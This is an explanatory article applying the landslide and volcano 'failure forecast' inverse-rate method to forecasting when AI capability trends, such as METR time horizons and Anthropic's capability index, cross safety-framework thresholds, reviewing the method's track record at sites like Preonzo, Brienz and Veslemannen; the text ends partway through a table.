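# Forecasting when AI will reach dangerous capability thresholds from accelerating trends

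## How an inverse-rate forecast works

An inverse-rate forecast predicts when an accelerating process will reach its breaking point. The forecaster measures how fast something is changing, divides one by that rate, plots the result against time, and extends the line until it meets zero. An inverse of zero would mean an infinite rate, which is impossible, so the process must break down at about that date. Landslide and volcano scientists have used the procedure since the 1980s, usually calling it the failure forecast method. They apply it to precursors, which are measurable quantities that change before the event, such as the speed of a creeping hillside or the number of small earthquakes under a volcano each day.

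Progress on tests of AI models has also been accelerating, at least by some measures. AI developers and governments would like to know when models will reach a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which people judge that a serious danger begins or that stronger safeguards are needed. One candidate is the ability to carry out AI research with little human help. If AI progress follows the same kind of curve as a failing slope, forecasters might be able to use the same line to estimate when models will reach a threshold.

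### The law behind the line

Teruki Fukuzono, a Japanese landslide researcher, built large model slopes of loam and sand, poured artificial rain on them until they collapsed, and tracked the surface with extensometers, instruments that measure displacement. Fukuzono (1985), in *A Method to Predict the Time of Slope Failure Caused by Rainfall*, reported a regularity in the last stage before collapse: plotted on logarithmic scales, acceleration rose in a straight line with velocity. Writing v for the velocity, that is

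dv/dt = A·v^α

where A is a positive constant and the exponent α (alpha) measures how strongly speed feeds acceleration. With α = 1, a slope moving twice as fast accelerates twice as hard. With α = 2 it accelerates four times as hard. Fukuzono's slopes usually gave values between 1.5 and 2.2.

In 1988 the volcanologist Barry Voight applied the law to eruptions, using v for the rate of any suitable precursor. *A Relation to Describe Rate-Dependent Material Failure* (Voight, 1989) extended it to metals, ice, concrete, polymers, rock and soil in the final stages of failure, under roughly constant stress and temperature.

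Take α = 2 first. By the chain rule, 1/v changes at the rate −(1/v²)·dv/dt. Put A·v² in place of dv/dt, and the v² cancels, leaving −A. The inverse rate therefore falls by the same amount every day, and integrating gives

1/v = A·(t_f − t)

where t_f is the finite-time date, the date at which the fitted curve becomes infinite. On a plot of 1/v against time this is a straight line that meets the axis at t_f.

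When α = 1, the law becomes dv/dt = A·v, whose solution is the exponential v = v₀·e^(A·t), where v₀ is the initial speed. Its inverse keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so there is no finite-time date to forecast. Bevilacqua, Pitman and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic enhancement of the Failure Forecast Method using a stochastic differential equation*, derive the general case by tracking v^(1−α) instead of 1/v. For any α above 1, that quantity falls linearly to zero, so a t_f exists. The ordinary inverse-rate plot is straight only at α = 2. It flattens as it nears the axis when α is between 1 and 2, and steepens when α is greater than 2.

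Rock accelerates towards failure because a crack concentrates stress at its tip. As the crack lengthens, the stress there rises, so the next step of growth needs less additional force and comes sooner. Kilburn (2018), in *Forecasting Volcanic Eruptions*, describes the end of the process as a steadily shrinking interval between growth steps, with runaway growth once the interval becomes infinitesimally small. Cracks also meet and join. This acceleration depends on the load staying constant. If engineers stabilise a slope, its movement slows and the inverse-rate curve turns back up.

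### Two readings on a hillside

Suppose a surveyor finds a slope moving at 10 mm a day on day 0 and 20 mm a day on day 10. The inverse rates are 0.10 and 0.05 days per millimetre. The inverse rate fell by 0.05 in ten days, so a straight line through the two values reaches zero on day 20.

*Prediction of Failure Time of a Slope by Reciprocal of Mean Velocity* (Fukuzono, 1990) gives the same calculation as a formula simple enough to use in an emergency. If r₁ and r₂ are the inverse rates at times t₁ and t₂, the predicted failure time is t_f = (r₁·t₂ − r₂·t₁)/(r₁ − r₂). In this example, t_f = (0.10 × 10 − 0.05 × 0)/(0.10 − 0.05) = 20.

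An exponential curve fits the two readings equally well but gives no date of collapse. It doubles every ten days, reaching 40 mm a day on day 20 and 80 mm a day on day 30.

| Day | Speed if α = 2 (mm a day) | Speed if exponential (mm a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 12 | 25 | 23 |
| 15 | 40 | 28 |
| 18 | 100 | 35 |
| 19 | 200 | 37 |
| 20 | infinite | 40 |

On day 12 the curves differ by 2 mm a day, which a surveyor could easily miss. By day 18 one is almost three times the other, but only two days remain.

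The forecast date also depends on which value of α above 1 is used. The same two readings give day 34 if α is 1.5 and about day 18 if α is 2.2, the two ends of Fukuzono's range. Hao, Cui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pseudoprospective forecasting of failure time* that users of the method commonly assume α = 2, which makes the forecast too early when the true value is lower and too late when it is higher.

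Fukuzono's 1990 paper sorts 90 phases of accelerating movement from 51 experiments and real failures in soil, rock, ice and metal. About 52% fitted α = 2, another 30% fitted some other value above 1, 12% were exponential, and the remaining 6% accelerated even more weakly. So even for material failure, the method's original field, the straight line is right only about half the time, though the fitted curve gives a finite failure date in about four cases out of five.

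The exponent can also change over time. Kilburn describes the months before the 1995 eruption of Soufriere Hills, on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. From January to July, the daily number of small earthquakes grew exponentially, doubling about every 39 days. From mid-August to the end of September, it held steady at about 17 a day. Then, in the first two weeks of November, the inverse rate fell along a straight line that would reach zero after about 15 days, and the volcano erupted on 15 November. Fitting only the first seven months would have given a very good exponential and no t_f.

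### From millimetres to time horizons

AI ability has no simple unit like the millimetre, so it is usually measured by time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert working time, that an AI system can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and co-authors (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced this measure. They estimated a horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

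METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the measurement, which uses over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the AI system six times on each task, then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. It measures difficulty, not how long the AI works, since models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success does not change abruptly to failure at the horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

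By late 2026, horizons were far longer, at about a working week, and were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These are the main figures from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

A quantity's doubling time is how long it would take to double at its current growth rate. In exponential growth, the doubling time is constant and the quantity stays finite on every date. In superexponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. Hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth in which the doubling time falls linearly to zero, so the quantity becomes infinite at a finite date.

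Only some superexponential curves are hyperbolic, meaning that they reach infinity at a finite date. Suppose the doubling time is 200 days this year, 100 next year and 50 the year after, and keeps halving annually. Growth becomes very fast, but the doubling time never reaches zero and the curve stays finite at every date. If instead each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first, so the curve is hyperbolic.

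Write H for the time horizon. A hyperbolic H has the form

H = C/(t_f − t)^q

with C and q positive constants. Its growth rate, as a fraction of its current size, is q/(t_f − t). Dividing ln 2 (about 0.693) by the growth rate gives the doubling time:

doubling time = ln 2·(t_f − t)/q

The doubling time falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t_f, so a plot of it against date can be used in the same way as the inverse-rate plot. On the hillside, where q = 1, the doubling time is 13.9 days on day 0 and 6.9 days on day 10, and the line through those two points again reaches zero on day 20.

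Unlike the plain inverse-rate plot, the doubling-time plot is straight for every α above 1 in the landslide law, so the forecaster need not guess α beforehand. In terms of that law, q equals 1/(α − 1). Fukuzono proposed the equivalent equation, without the factor of ln 2, in 1985 for slopes where α is not 2. But growth rates are harder to estimate than levels, which adds to the error in the forecast date.

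METR's time horizons give a rough example of the plot for AI. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put their doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the part of 2025 up to August. With the last two figures placed at the midpoints of their periods, the doubling time falls 50 days in about ten months. A line through those two points reaches zero in the summer of 2027. The same line gives a doubling time of about 40 days by November 2026, but the reported figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The comparison is loose because a doubling time fitted over many months lags behind a falling curve, but the gap is wide, and two points are weak support for a trend line.

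The analogy is also inexact because time horizons may not measure change as consistently as a physical unit such as millimetres a day. A doubling from 10 to 20 millimetres a day is the same kind of change as a doubling from 100 to 200. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Time horizons in the 2-to-30-minute range would double quickly even if underlying ability grew at a constant pace.

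Some forecasters prefer a capabilities index, a single score that combines many benchmarks by estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. The research institute Epoch AI has one called the ECI, and the AI developer Anthropic has an internal version called the AECI. If an index gains a fixed number of points whenever the time horizon doubles, exponential progress appears on it as a straight line. Hyperbolic progress appears as a curve that keeps steepening, and the inverse-rate plot then applies directly, with v as the number of points gained per year.

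EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports one such steepening on the AECI. A 1.9-fold speed-up cuts the inverse rate almost in half. Either hyperbolic growth or a single switch from one exponential to a faster one could cause that drop. Which of the two it is depends on whether AI progress feeds on itself, as crack growth does, through AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses that subject.

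### Dating a threshold

A hillside fails close to the predicted date, t_f. Voight argued that t_f is slightly late, and so unsafe, because real slopes fail at a finite speed, before reaching the infinite speed the formula gives at t_f. In some of Fukuzono's experiments, the line flattened at the last moment and the slope failed a little after t_f. In one run of about 40 minutes, the formula stopped matching the movement only for roughly the last 15 seconds.

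A capability threshold is another matter, because it is a finite level that might lie well short of the runaway. Call it H*. Setting H equal to H* in the hyperbolic formula and solving for time gives the crossing date:

t* = t_f − (C/H*)^(1/q)

The threshold date t* always comes before t_f. On the example slope, C is 200 and q is 1, so a limit of 100 mm a day is reached on day 18. In volcanology, Voight and Cornelius (1991), in *Prospects for eruption prediction in near real-time*, similarly extend the inverse-rate curve to an intercept chosen in advance, which need not be zero. The higher the threshold is relative to today's level, the closer t* is to t_f. With q = 1, a threshold at twice today's level is reached halfway to t_f, and one at ten times today's level is reached 90% of the way there.

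An exponential trend can also give a date for crossing a threshold, even though it has no t_f. If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every D months, it reaches H* after D·log₂(H*/H₀) months. For example, if the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches a working month (160 hours) after two doublings, in late June 2027, and a working year (2,000 hours) after 5.6 doublings, in the summer of 2028. Hyperbolic growth would change how soon these dates come.

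Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, used the exponential method in January 2026. The best measured model then had a horizon of about five hours, and a little under two doublings a year implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra raised the central guess to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the next model in the series, released two and a half months after its predecessor, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours.

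If METR's estimates of human working time are all too high by the same factor, every horizon is too high by that factor, which changes the date a threshold is crossed but not the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis under different assumptions about the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, that shifts the date of any threshold by a little over four months.

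## The method's record on landslides and volcanoes

Almost any collapse looks predictable afterwards, because analysts who know the date can adjust their choice of sensor and starting point for the acceleration until the fitted line meets the axis at that date. A fair test of inverse-rate forecasting counts only dates calculated before the event, or at least from data that existed before it. There are few such cases, and in some of the best-known successes the forecast date was only part of what persuaded people to leave.

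### Collapses that people saw coming

In December 1967, old tension cracks began to open in one wall of Chuquicamata, an open-pit mine in Chile. Engineers put stakes, extensometers and a seismograph on the wall and followed its movement for over a year. *A Case Study of Slope Stability at the Chuquicamata Mine, Chile* (Kennedy, Bratt and colleagues, 1972) reports that the team accurately predicted the date of the collapse about five weeks ahead. The mine had time to reroute its trucks and trains, and it closed for only two and a half days. The collapse in 1969 injured nobody and damaged no equipment. Fukuzono did not publish the inverse-rate plot until 1985, so Chuquicamata is a success for extrapolating slope movement in general.

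Intrieri, Carlà and Gigli report in *Forecasting the time of failure of landslides at slope-scale* that most documented applications of the method come from mining, where workers' safety and the cost of a needless stoppage justify expensive monitoring. At two open-pit gold mines in Nevada, the inverse-rate method accurately forecast three large failures, of 1, 2 and 18 million cubic metres. It forecast the largest three months ahead.

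Preonzo, a village in southern Switzerland, has a more detailed record. Residents found a new crack in the slope above it in 1989, and the movement increased from 2006. By 2010 geologists had five extensometers across the cracks and an automatic surveying instrument in the valley that tracked 14 reflectors on the rock face. In early May 2012, after several days of heavy rain, the slope sped up. On 6 May officials evacuated the factories below and closed the nearest road. Two days later the rain stopped, the slope slowed and they lifted the measures. The slope then accelerated again, and officials ordered a second evacuation on 12 May. Early on 15 May about 210,000 cubic metres of rock came down without hurting anyone.

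The evacuation in force when the slope collapsed had therefore begun three days earlier, and it was the second in a week. Lei and Sornette, in *A robust multi-indicator framework for landslide early warning*, credit it to a warning system based on speed thresholds, which needs no forecast date. The crisis team also had inverse-rate forecasts, and the sensor records show that these could have been accurate. Straight-line fits to data up to 14 May gave the correct collapse date for ten of the twelve sensors and a date one day late for the other two.

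In April, the same fits had given widely varying forecasts. On several days, the fits for three of the extensometers and all the reflectors on the fast-moving part of the slope predicted a collapse the next day. A probability curve fitted to the sensors' forecasts on 18 April gives a 43% chance of collapse within five days, but the slope collapsed almost four weeks later. By 14 May, the same calculation gives a 65% chance of collapse within the next day and 99% within the next two days. Someone relying only on these forecasts would have evacuated the factories repeatedly in April.

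A cruder forecast was possible earlier. Petley (2016), in *Forecasting the time of failure*, describes an inverse-rate fit by the geologist Simon Loew and colleagues that used data only up to the end of 2011, more than four months before the collapse. The fit correctly placed the failure in 2012, though Loew's team published it after the collapse and Petley regards it as only an approximation.

### Brienz, where the date kept moving

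Swiss authorities evacuated the village of Brienz in time, but nobody managed to forecast the date when the slope above it would collapse. The evacuation took place between 9 and 12 May 2023, and the slope collapsed late on 15 June. The debris stopped 35 metres from the school.

The Brienz slope was closely monitored, with two radars, 14 permanent satellite-positioning stations, a robotic surveying station, time-lapse cameras and seismometers. Even so, Loew, Huwiler and colleagues (2023), in *Summary of the 15 June 2023 Brienz/Brinzauls rockslide collapse*, write that from May at the latest neither Voight's law nor an inverse-rate plot could reliably describe the movement. They had to keep revising every predicted failure time because the exponent α kept changing. By the beginning of May the slope was moving at over 100 mm a day, already very fast for a brittle rockslide, but it held together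 for another six weeks and reached up to 80 metres a day.

Loew and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of materials in the slope. Their working hypothesis is that the hard dolomite in the sliding mass was gradually breaking up, which tends to produce runaway acceleration, while the crushed rock at its base was deforming plastically and resisted more strongly the faster it slid. Rockfalls from the edges also changed the speed for short periods. Voight's law has a single exponent for the whole process, but here the balance between the processes kept shifting.

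The forecasters were also unsure what kind of event they should be trying to date. In September 2022 the geologists gave a 60% chance to faster sliding with more rockfall, 30% to a moderately rapid debris slide, and 10% to a very rapid rock avalanche. In the most likely scenario, there might have been no single moment of collapse. On 10 May, with the evacuation under way, Petley (2023) wrote that the slope was almost certain to fail eventually, but that it was less clear when and how. The authorities kept the villagers safe by moving them out early and accepting a wait that turned out to last about five weeks.

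### Sixteen alerts at Veslemannen

Veslemannen was a steep patch of rock high above Romsdalen, a valley in western Norway. The Norwegian Water Resources and Energy Directorate (NVE), which manages the country's landslide risk, monitored it continuously by radar from October 2014. NVE had raised its highest alert, red, 16 times by the time 54,000 cubic metres of the rock collapsed on 5 September 2019. Every red alert meant an evacuation, and Petley (2019), in *Veslemannen in Norway*, reported that 11 residents had to leave each time.

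*Movements, failure and climatic control of the Veslemannen rockslide, Western Norway* (Kristensen, Czekirda and colleagues, 2021) is the monitoring team's account of the rockslide. During the first evacuation, in October 2014, the team used inverse-rate forecasting "relatively uncritically", and the slope did not collapse then. Over the following seasons, the team learned that water was driving the movement. Rain seeped through the broken rock into the sliding zone and probably raised the water pressure there. The upper slope usually reached its top speed 2 to 12 hours after the heaviest rain, then slowed again.

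The effect was much stronger in autumn. Kristensen and colleagues think that a frozen layer near the surface kept water out in spring, because even rapid snowmelt hardly moved the slope then. As the ice thawed over the summer, rain could reach the sliding zone, and the slope reacted more and more strongly. Around October the surface froze again and movement almost stopped. Each autumn could therefore bring several sharp accelerations that ended without a collapse.

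Forecasters cannot use an inverse-rate plot to distinguish such a burst from the approach to collapse while it is happening. Suppose rain raises a slope's speed from 50 to 200 mm a day over two days. The inverse rate falls from 0.02 to 0.005 days per millimetre, and a straight line through those values reaches zero 16 hours later. If the rain then stops and the slope slows down, the forecast is wrong. Voight's law assumes a constant load, and a rainstorm violates that assumption. According to Intrieri and colleagues, a slope that begins to accelerate can either collapse or slow down and settle into a new equilibrium.

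NVE stopped using the method to set alerts and relied instead on speed thresholds for different parts of the slope, sometimes together with the weather forecast. The 15 evacuations without a collapse were therefore mostly not failed inverse-rate forecasts, but they show how often the slope accelerated dangerously and then stopped.

Meanwhile the rock was getting weaker. The upper part moved about 0.8 metres a year from 2014 to 2016, 1.9 metres in 2017 and 9 metres in 2018. The team raised its speed limits at least once a year, yet the slope kept exceeding them. The slope was clearly getting closer to collapse, but the team couldn't tell which burst of movement would be the last.

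Unlike the earlier accelerations, the final one began slowly around 23 August 2019 without any rain or snowmelt to explain it. NVE raised the warning level to orange on 28 August and to red on 31 August. On 5 September rain began at midnight, 19 mm fell by mid-afternoon, and the slope sped up in three steps. The lower part gave way at 20:58, and most of the rest followed within minutes.

Kristensen and colleagues fitted one inverse-rate line to the slow acceleration before the rain and another to the rainy day itself, at three points tracked by the radar:

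| Radar point | Date from 23 August to 4 September data | Error | Time from 5 September data, up to 15:00 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3 (upper slope) | 7 September, 14:26 | 41 hours late | 16:04 | 5 hours early |
| P4 | 6 September, 08:45 | 12 hours late | 16:13 | 5 hours early |
| P6 (foot of slope) | 7 September, 08:32 | 36 hours late | 15:47 | 5 hours early |

They consider both sets of dates credible. They think the slope was about to fail anyway, that the rain brought the collapse forward, and that the end of the rain then delayed it by a few hours.

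These are small errors for a slope that had been at risk of collapse for five years, so the team calls the method useful in the final phase. But the team chose the two fitting periods after the collapse. The measurements behind the first set of lines were also noisy. With correlation coefficients of 0.65 to 0.69, the lines account for less than half of the variation in the inverse rate. The lines for the last day use data up to 15:00, when the slope began moving too fast for the radar to follow, and anyone drawing them then would have expected a collapse in about an hour. NVE plotted inverse rates more often in the last days, but it still did not use them to set the hazard level. Kristensen and colleagues warn that fitting a line to the right date is easy in retrospect, but forecasting the date in advance remains difficult.

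The team also rejects the description of the other 15 alerts as false alarms. A red alert meant that the hazard of a rock avalanche was high, not that one would happen, and the team considers it critical to explain this difference to the public. Where a collapse could do great harm, it prefers some unnecessary evacuations to a missing alert. This is reasonable, and it means that the absence of a collapse after one alert does not prove that alert wrong. Still, about one in sixteen red alerts at Veslemannen was followed by the main collapse, which gives some idea of the probability behind an alert. The team attributes the residents' continued acceptance of the system to the time it spent talking to them, the police and the media. It says that, in hindsight, building physical protection early on might have been better.

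The opposite error can be far worse. The slope above the Vajont reservoir in northern Italy had twice accelerated and then slowed, and experts expected it to slow again in 1963. Instead, 270 million cubic metres of rock slid into the water, and the wave killed almost 2,000 people in the villages downstream.

### Replaying the data day by day

Researchers can remove some of the hindsight by replaying an old record and giving the model only the measurements available up to each day. Lei and Sornette did this for Preonzo, Veslemannen and Stampa. Stampa is a Norwegian rock slope above a busy road, and it collapsed in two stages on 1 and 3 July 2023.

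Their model is more flexible than a straight inverse-rate line. It fits the slope's displacement with a curve that accelerates towards a particular date. It also includes oscillations that speed up as the date approaches, to represent the stop-and-go movement of real slopes. The researchers repeat each fit on 20 artificially varied versions of the data to see how far the date moves. They also check the exponent of the fitted curve. If it is above a certain value, the curve no longer becomes infinite, and they treat the date as meaningless.

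Even so, the predicted dates became useful only late at each site. At Preonzo, the range of possible dates was still broad in late April. It narrowed sharply around the right day only on 14 May, the day before the collapse, and the estimates never settled for long. At Veslemannen, the estimates scattered and drifted through most of the summer and stayed near the true date only in the last few weeks. At Stampa, the model produced some narrow ranges on 28 and 29 June, but they lay very close to the time of calculation and moved forward with it. The estimates became stable on 30 June, and the first collapse came just after midnight that night.

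Lei and Sornette therefore propose a warning system that does not use the forecast date to trigger alerts. The warning level depends mainly on whether days of fast movement are becoming more common relative to slow days, and whether the fastest days have become too extreme to fit the slope's usual pattern. When run on past data from Veslemannen, the system turns red about three weeks before the collapse, but it also spends most of the period from November 2018 to mid-August 2019 on orange. All three slopes in the test eventually collapsed, so the results cannot show how often the system would turn red for a slope that never collapses.

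### Eruptions and earthquakes

Volcanoes offer more cases because some erupt many times while monitored by the same instruments. In *Real-time eruption forecasting using the material Failure Forecast Method with a Bayesian approach*, Boué, Lesage and colleagues (2015) applied the method to small earthquakes that preceded explosions at Volcán de Colima in Mexico. Software sorted the earthquakes by type, and at each moment the model used the data so far to calculate a probability for every possible eruption time. When the earthquakes built up in a single acceleration, the forecasts became accurate and reliable after about 80% of the build-up had passed. Sequences with several accelerations were harder to forecast.

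*Performance of the 'material Failure Forecast Method' in real-time situations* (Boué and colleagues, 2016) reported a larger test, covering 64 build-ups to eruptions at Colima, at Piton de la Fournaise on the island of Réunion, and at Soufriere Hills. The method suited 62% of them. With the complete record, it successfully forecast half of the 64 eruptions. With only the data available in real time, the share fell to 36%, or about 23 eruptions.

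The same test had better results for forecasts the researchers called reliable, meaning that the range of dates was narrow and stayed stable as new data came in. Among the cases that met these criteria, 83% of the real-time forecasts succeeded. A narrow, stable range therefore gives forecasters some evidence, before the event, that the date is right, although many eruptions never produce such a range.

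Forecast accuracy also depends on the material. Vasseur, Wadsworth and colleagues (2015), in *Heterogeneity: The key to failure forecasting*, made artificial rock-like samples with different amounts of pore space and loaded them until they broke, while recording the faint sounds of cracking. Forecasts were much more accurate for the more porous, uneven samples. Cracks in an uneven material start in many places and stop at pores, so many small failures come before the large one, whereas a uniform material can break with very little warning.

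The idea worked poorly for large earthquakes. In the 1990s some seismologists proposed that smaller earthquakes across a wide region release energy at an accelerating rate in the years before a major one, following the same kind of finite-time curve. Studies found this pattern, known as accelerating seismic release or accelerating moment release, before many past earthquakes. But researchers had often chosen the area and starting date separately for each earthquake to get the clearest acceleration.

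Hardebeck, Felzer and Michael (2008) tested the effect of that freedom in *Improved tests reveal that the accelerating moment release hypothesis is statistically insignificant*. They generated artificial earthquake catalogues with ordinary clustering, such as aftershocks, but no build-up to large events. When they searched these catalogues in the same way, they found similar accelerations. In the real records, they could also find the opposite pattern, a slowdown before large earthquakes, with the same search. A curve that fits many past events well may have no predictive value if the analyst chose the data window after seeing the outcome. This also applies to someone choosing which AI benchmark to extrapolate, and from which year.

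### When the date was usable

The method has done best on a single, uninterrupted acceleration. It gave good forecasts for Colima's simple build-ups, and at Veslemannen it did better in the last two weeks than in the previous five years, when rain caused repeated bursts of movement. AI progress might have similar bursts. A one-off improvement in training methods might speed up a benchmark trend for a year and then fade, and during that year the plot would look like the start of a runaway acceleration.

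Frequent measurements helped as well, because forecasters could redraw the line many times before the slope collapsed. The radar at Veslemannen could take an image every few minutes, and the extensometers at Preonzo reported at least once an hour. AI developers release leading models months apart, so forecasters of AI progress have far fewer data points. But frequent measurements were not enough for a reliable forecast at Brienz, where geologists were unsure what kind of failure was coming. Forecasters of AI capabilities have a similar difficulty if nobody has yet seen a system cross the threshold.

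Finally, most of the accurate forecasts came late, with a day left at Preonzo and Stampa and in the last fifth of the build-up at Colima. The exceptions, five weeks ahead at Chuquicamata and three months ahead in Nevada, both come from mines. Intrieri and colleagues repeat earlier researchers' advice that the method does not suit long-range predictions and that users should update it constantly.

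## Choosing the threshold and the measurement series

Like the geologists at Brienz, forecasters of dangerous AI have to decide what kind of event to date. It is reasonable to fear "AI that could help someone cause a pandemic," but no test measures that directly. Before extrapolating a trend, a forecaster has to restate the danger as a level that a measurement could reach, then find a series of measurements that is approaching that level. This isn't always possible, because some thresholds have no usable series and some well-known series aren't tied to any particular threshold.

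### Making a danger testable

AI developers have done part of this work in their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which abilities require stronger safeguards. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set its "High" threshold for biology at the point where a model gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. This definition is specific enough to suggest a test. A researcher could recruit people with basic training, let half of them use the model, and compare how far each group gets on harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills. But the framework does not define how much help is "meaningful". It might be a 10% rise in the success rate or a tripling, and a forecaster must pick a number to predict a date.

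OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity covers models that remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. A model could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Evaluators can test this without volunteers by building a practice network and counting how often the model breaks in, but they have to decide how well defended the network should be.

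Developers also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's version history for its Responsible Scaling Policy lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them from the last four months of that period. The May version changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers updates to that threshold and to the one for automated AI research. A forecast date therefore applies to one version of a threshold, and a new version can change the date even if the models stay the same.

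A developer's response to reaching a threshold also varies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 version, Anthropic committed to keep specific protections in place once its models reached the chemical and biological thresholds, including filters on what the model will answer, access controls and security measures. At the threshold for automated research, it committed to pursue goals from a public roadmap. A forecaster needs to know which commitment the forecast date applies to, because a roadmap goal may not have to be met by that date, as a filter would.

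### A threshold that is a speed

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

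Most capability thresholds are levels of ability, but this one is a rate of change, which suits an inverse-rate plot. Progress reaches the threshold when its rate v equals 2v₀, where v₀ is the fastest sustained earlier rate in index points per year. At that point, the inverse rate has fallen to half its starting value. If the inverse rate falls in a straight line from date t₀ to zero at the finite-time date t_f, progress crosses the threshold exactly halfway between the two dates. For example, an acceleration that began in January 2026 with t_f in January 2028 would cross it in January 2027. If the index kept rising at the constant rate v₀, progress would never cross the threshold, however capable the models became.

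The date depends heavily on the earlier rate that Anthropic uses as its baseline. METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how much. When METR revised its measurements in January 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Progress twice as fast would mean a doubling time of 98, 65 or 44 days. The latest figure, about 110 days, is close to 98 but far from 44. Anthropic applies its threshold to its own progress and does not use this series, but it also has to choose a baseline and decide when AI began contributing "much".

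Checking the condition about causes requires evidence from inside the company about what sped up the research, because no trend line can show this. METR went to Anthropic in autumn 2026 to examine such evidence.

The phrase "observe or expect" also matters to forecasters because it lets a forecast trigger the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic relied on expected progress when it declared the threshold met in November 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) treats the threshold as an early warning, so a company could cross it while the risk of catastrophe was still low.

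### Four candidate series

In a measurement series used to forecast when AI will reach a threshold, a step of a given size should mean the same thing anywhere on the scale. The series also needs enough data points to show a curve, a clear connection to the danger, and a maximum no lower than the threshold.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes METR's original time horizon series, which used 170 tasks and 12 leading models from 2019 to 2025. METR later extended that version to 33 models but re-estimated only 14 for the January 2026 revision. Of those 14, 11 had been the best available when they came out, and 11 data points make it hard to tell one curve from another. The tasks are all technical computer work, so the series is relevant to automated AI research and hacking but hardly at all to biology.

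A capabilities index can draw on many more benchmarks, and its developers can add harder ones when models master the old ones, so it has no fixed ceiling. The AECI is also the measure that METR reported in its study of Anthropic. But it has few data points, and not all of them are independent. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of the AECI with different selections of models. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay thinks they are other versions of the same systems. They differ from their public counterparts by 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the current trend of 29 points a year. If the chart allows for a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. Without the jump, the ratio is about 1.9, so the choice of trend line makes a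 large difference to how close the measure is to a threshold of 2.

An index that covers many subjects can still emphasise a few. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures but warns that they are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) because software can check the answers. Faster progress in these fields may not mean faster progress towards a biological threshold.

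The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long human experts would need for the cyber tasks that models can complete. In December 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling about every eight months. Of the four series, this is the most closely linked to a cyber threshold, and it uses the same unit as METR's. Its weakness is that the tasks use practice targets, while on a real network people may be watching and responding.

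Anthropic publishes a more direct measure of automation, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. The company estimates, using ratings from its own models, that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

A share cannot exceed 100%, so this trend cannot follow a hyperbola to its end, even though it looks explosive. If the February figure was exactly 1%, the inverse of the share fell from 100 to 3.8 in six months. A straight line through those two values reaches 1, meaning that Claude leads all the research, about five days after the August reading, and reaches zero two days later. An S-shaped curve is more sensible. A logistic curve through the same two readings passes 50% in October 2026 and 90% around February 2027. This forecast still assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude already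 leads. The share also depends on how the rating models judge who "led" a project, and it may grow partly because Anthropic reorganised its work, not only because Claude improved.

| Series | Meaning of a step | Data points | Nearest threshold | Room to rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | Hours of human work, unevenly related to difficulty | 11 leading models in the January 2026 version | Automated AI research | Until the long tasks run out |
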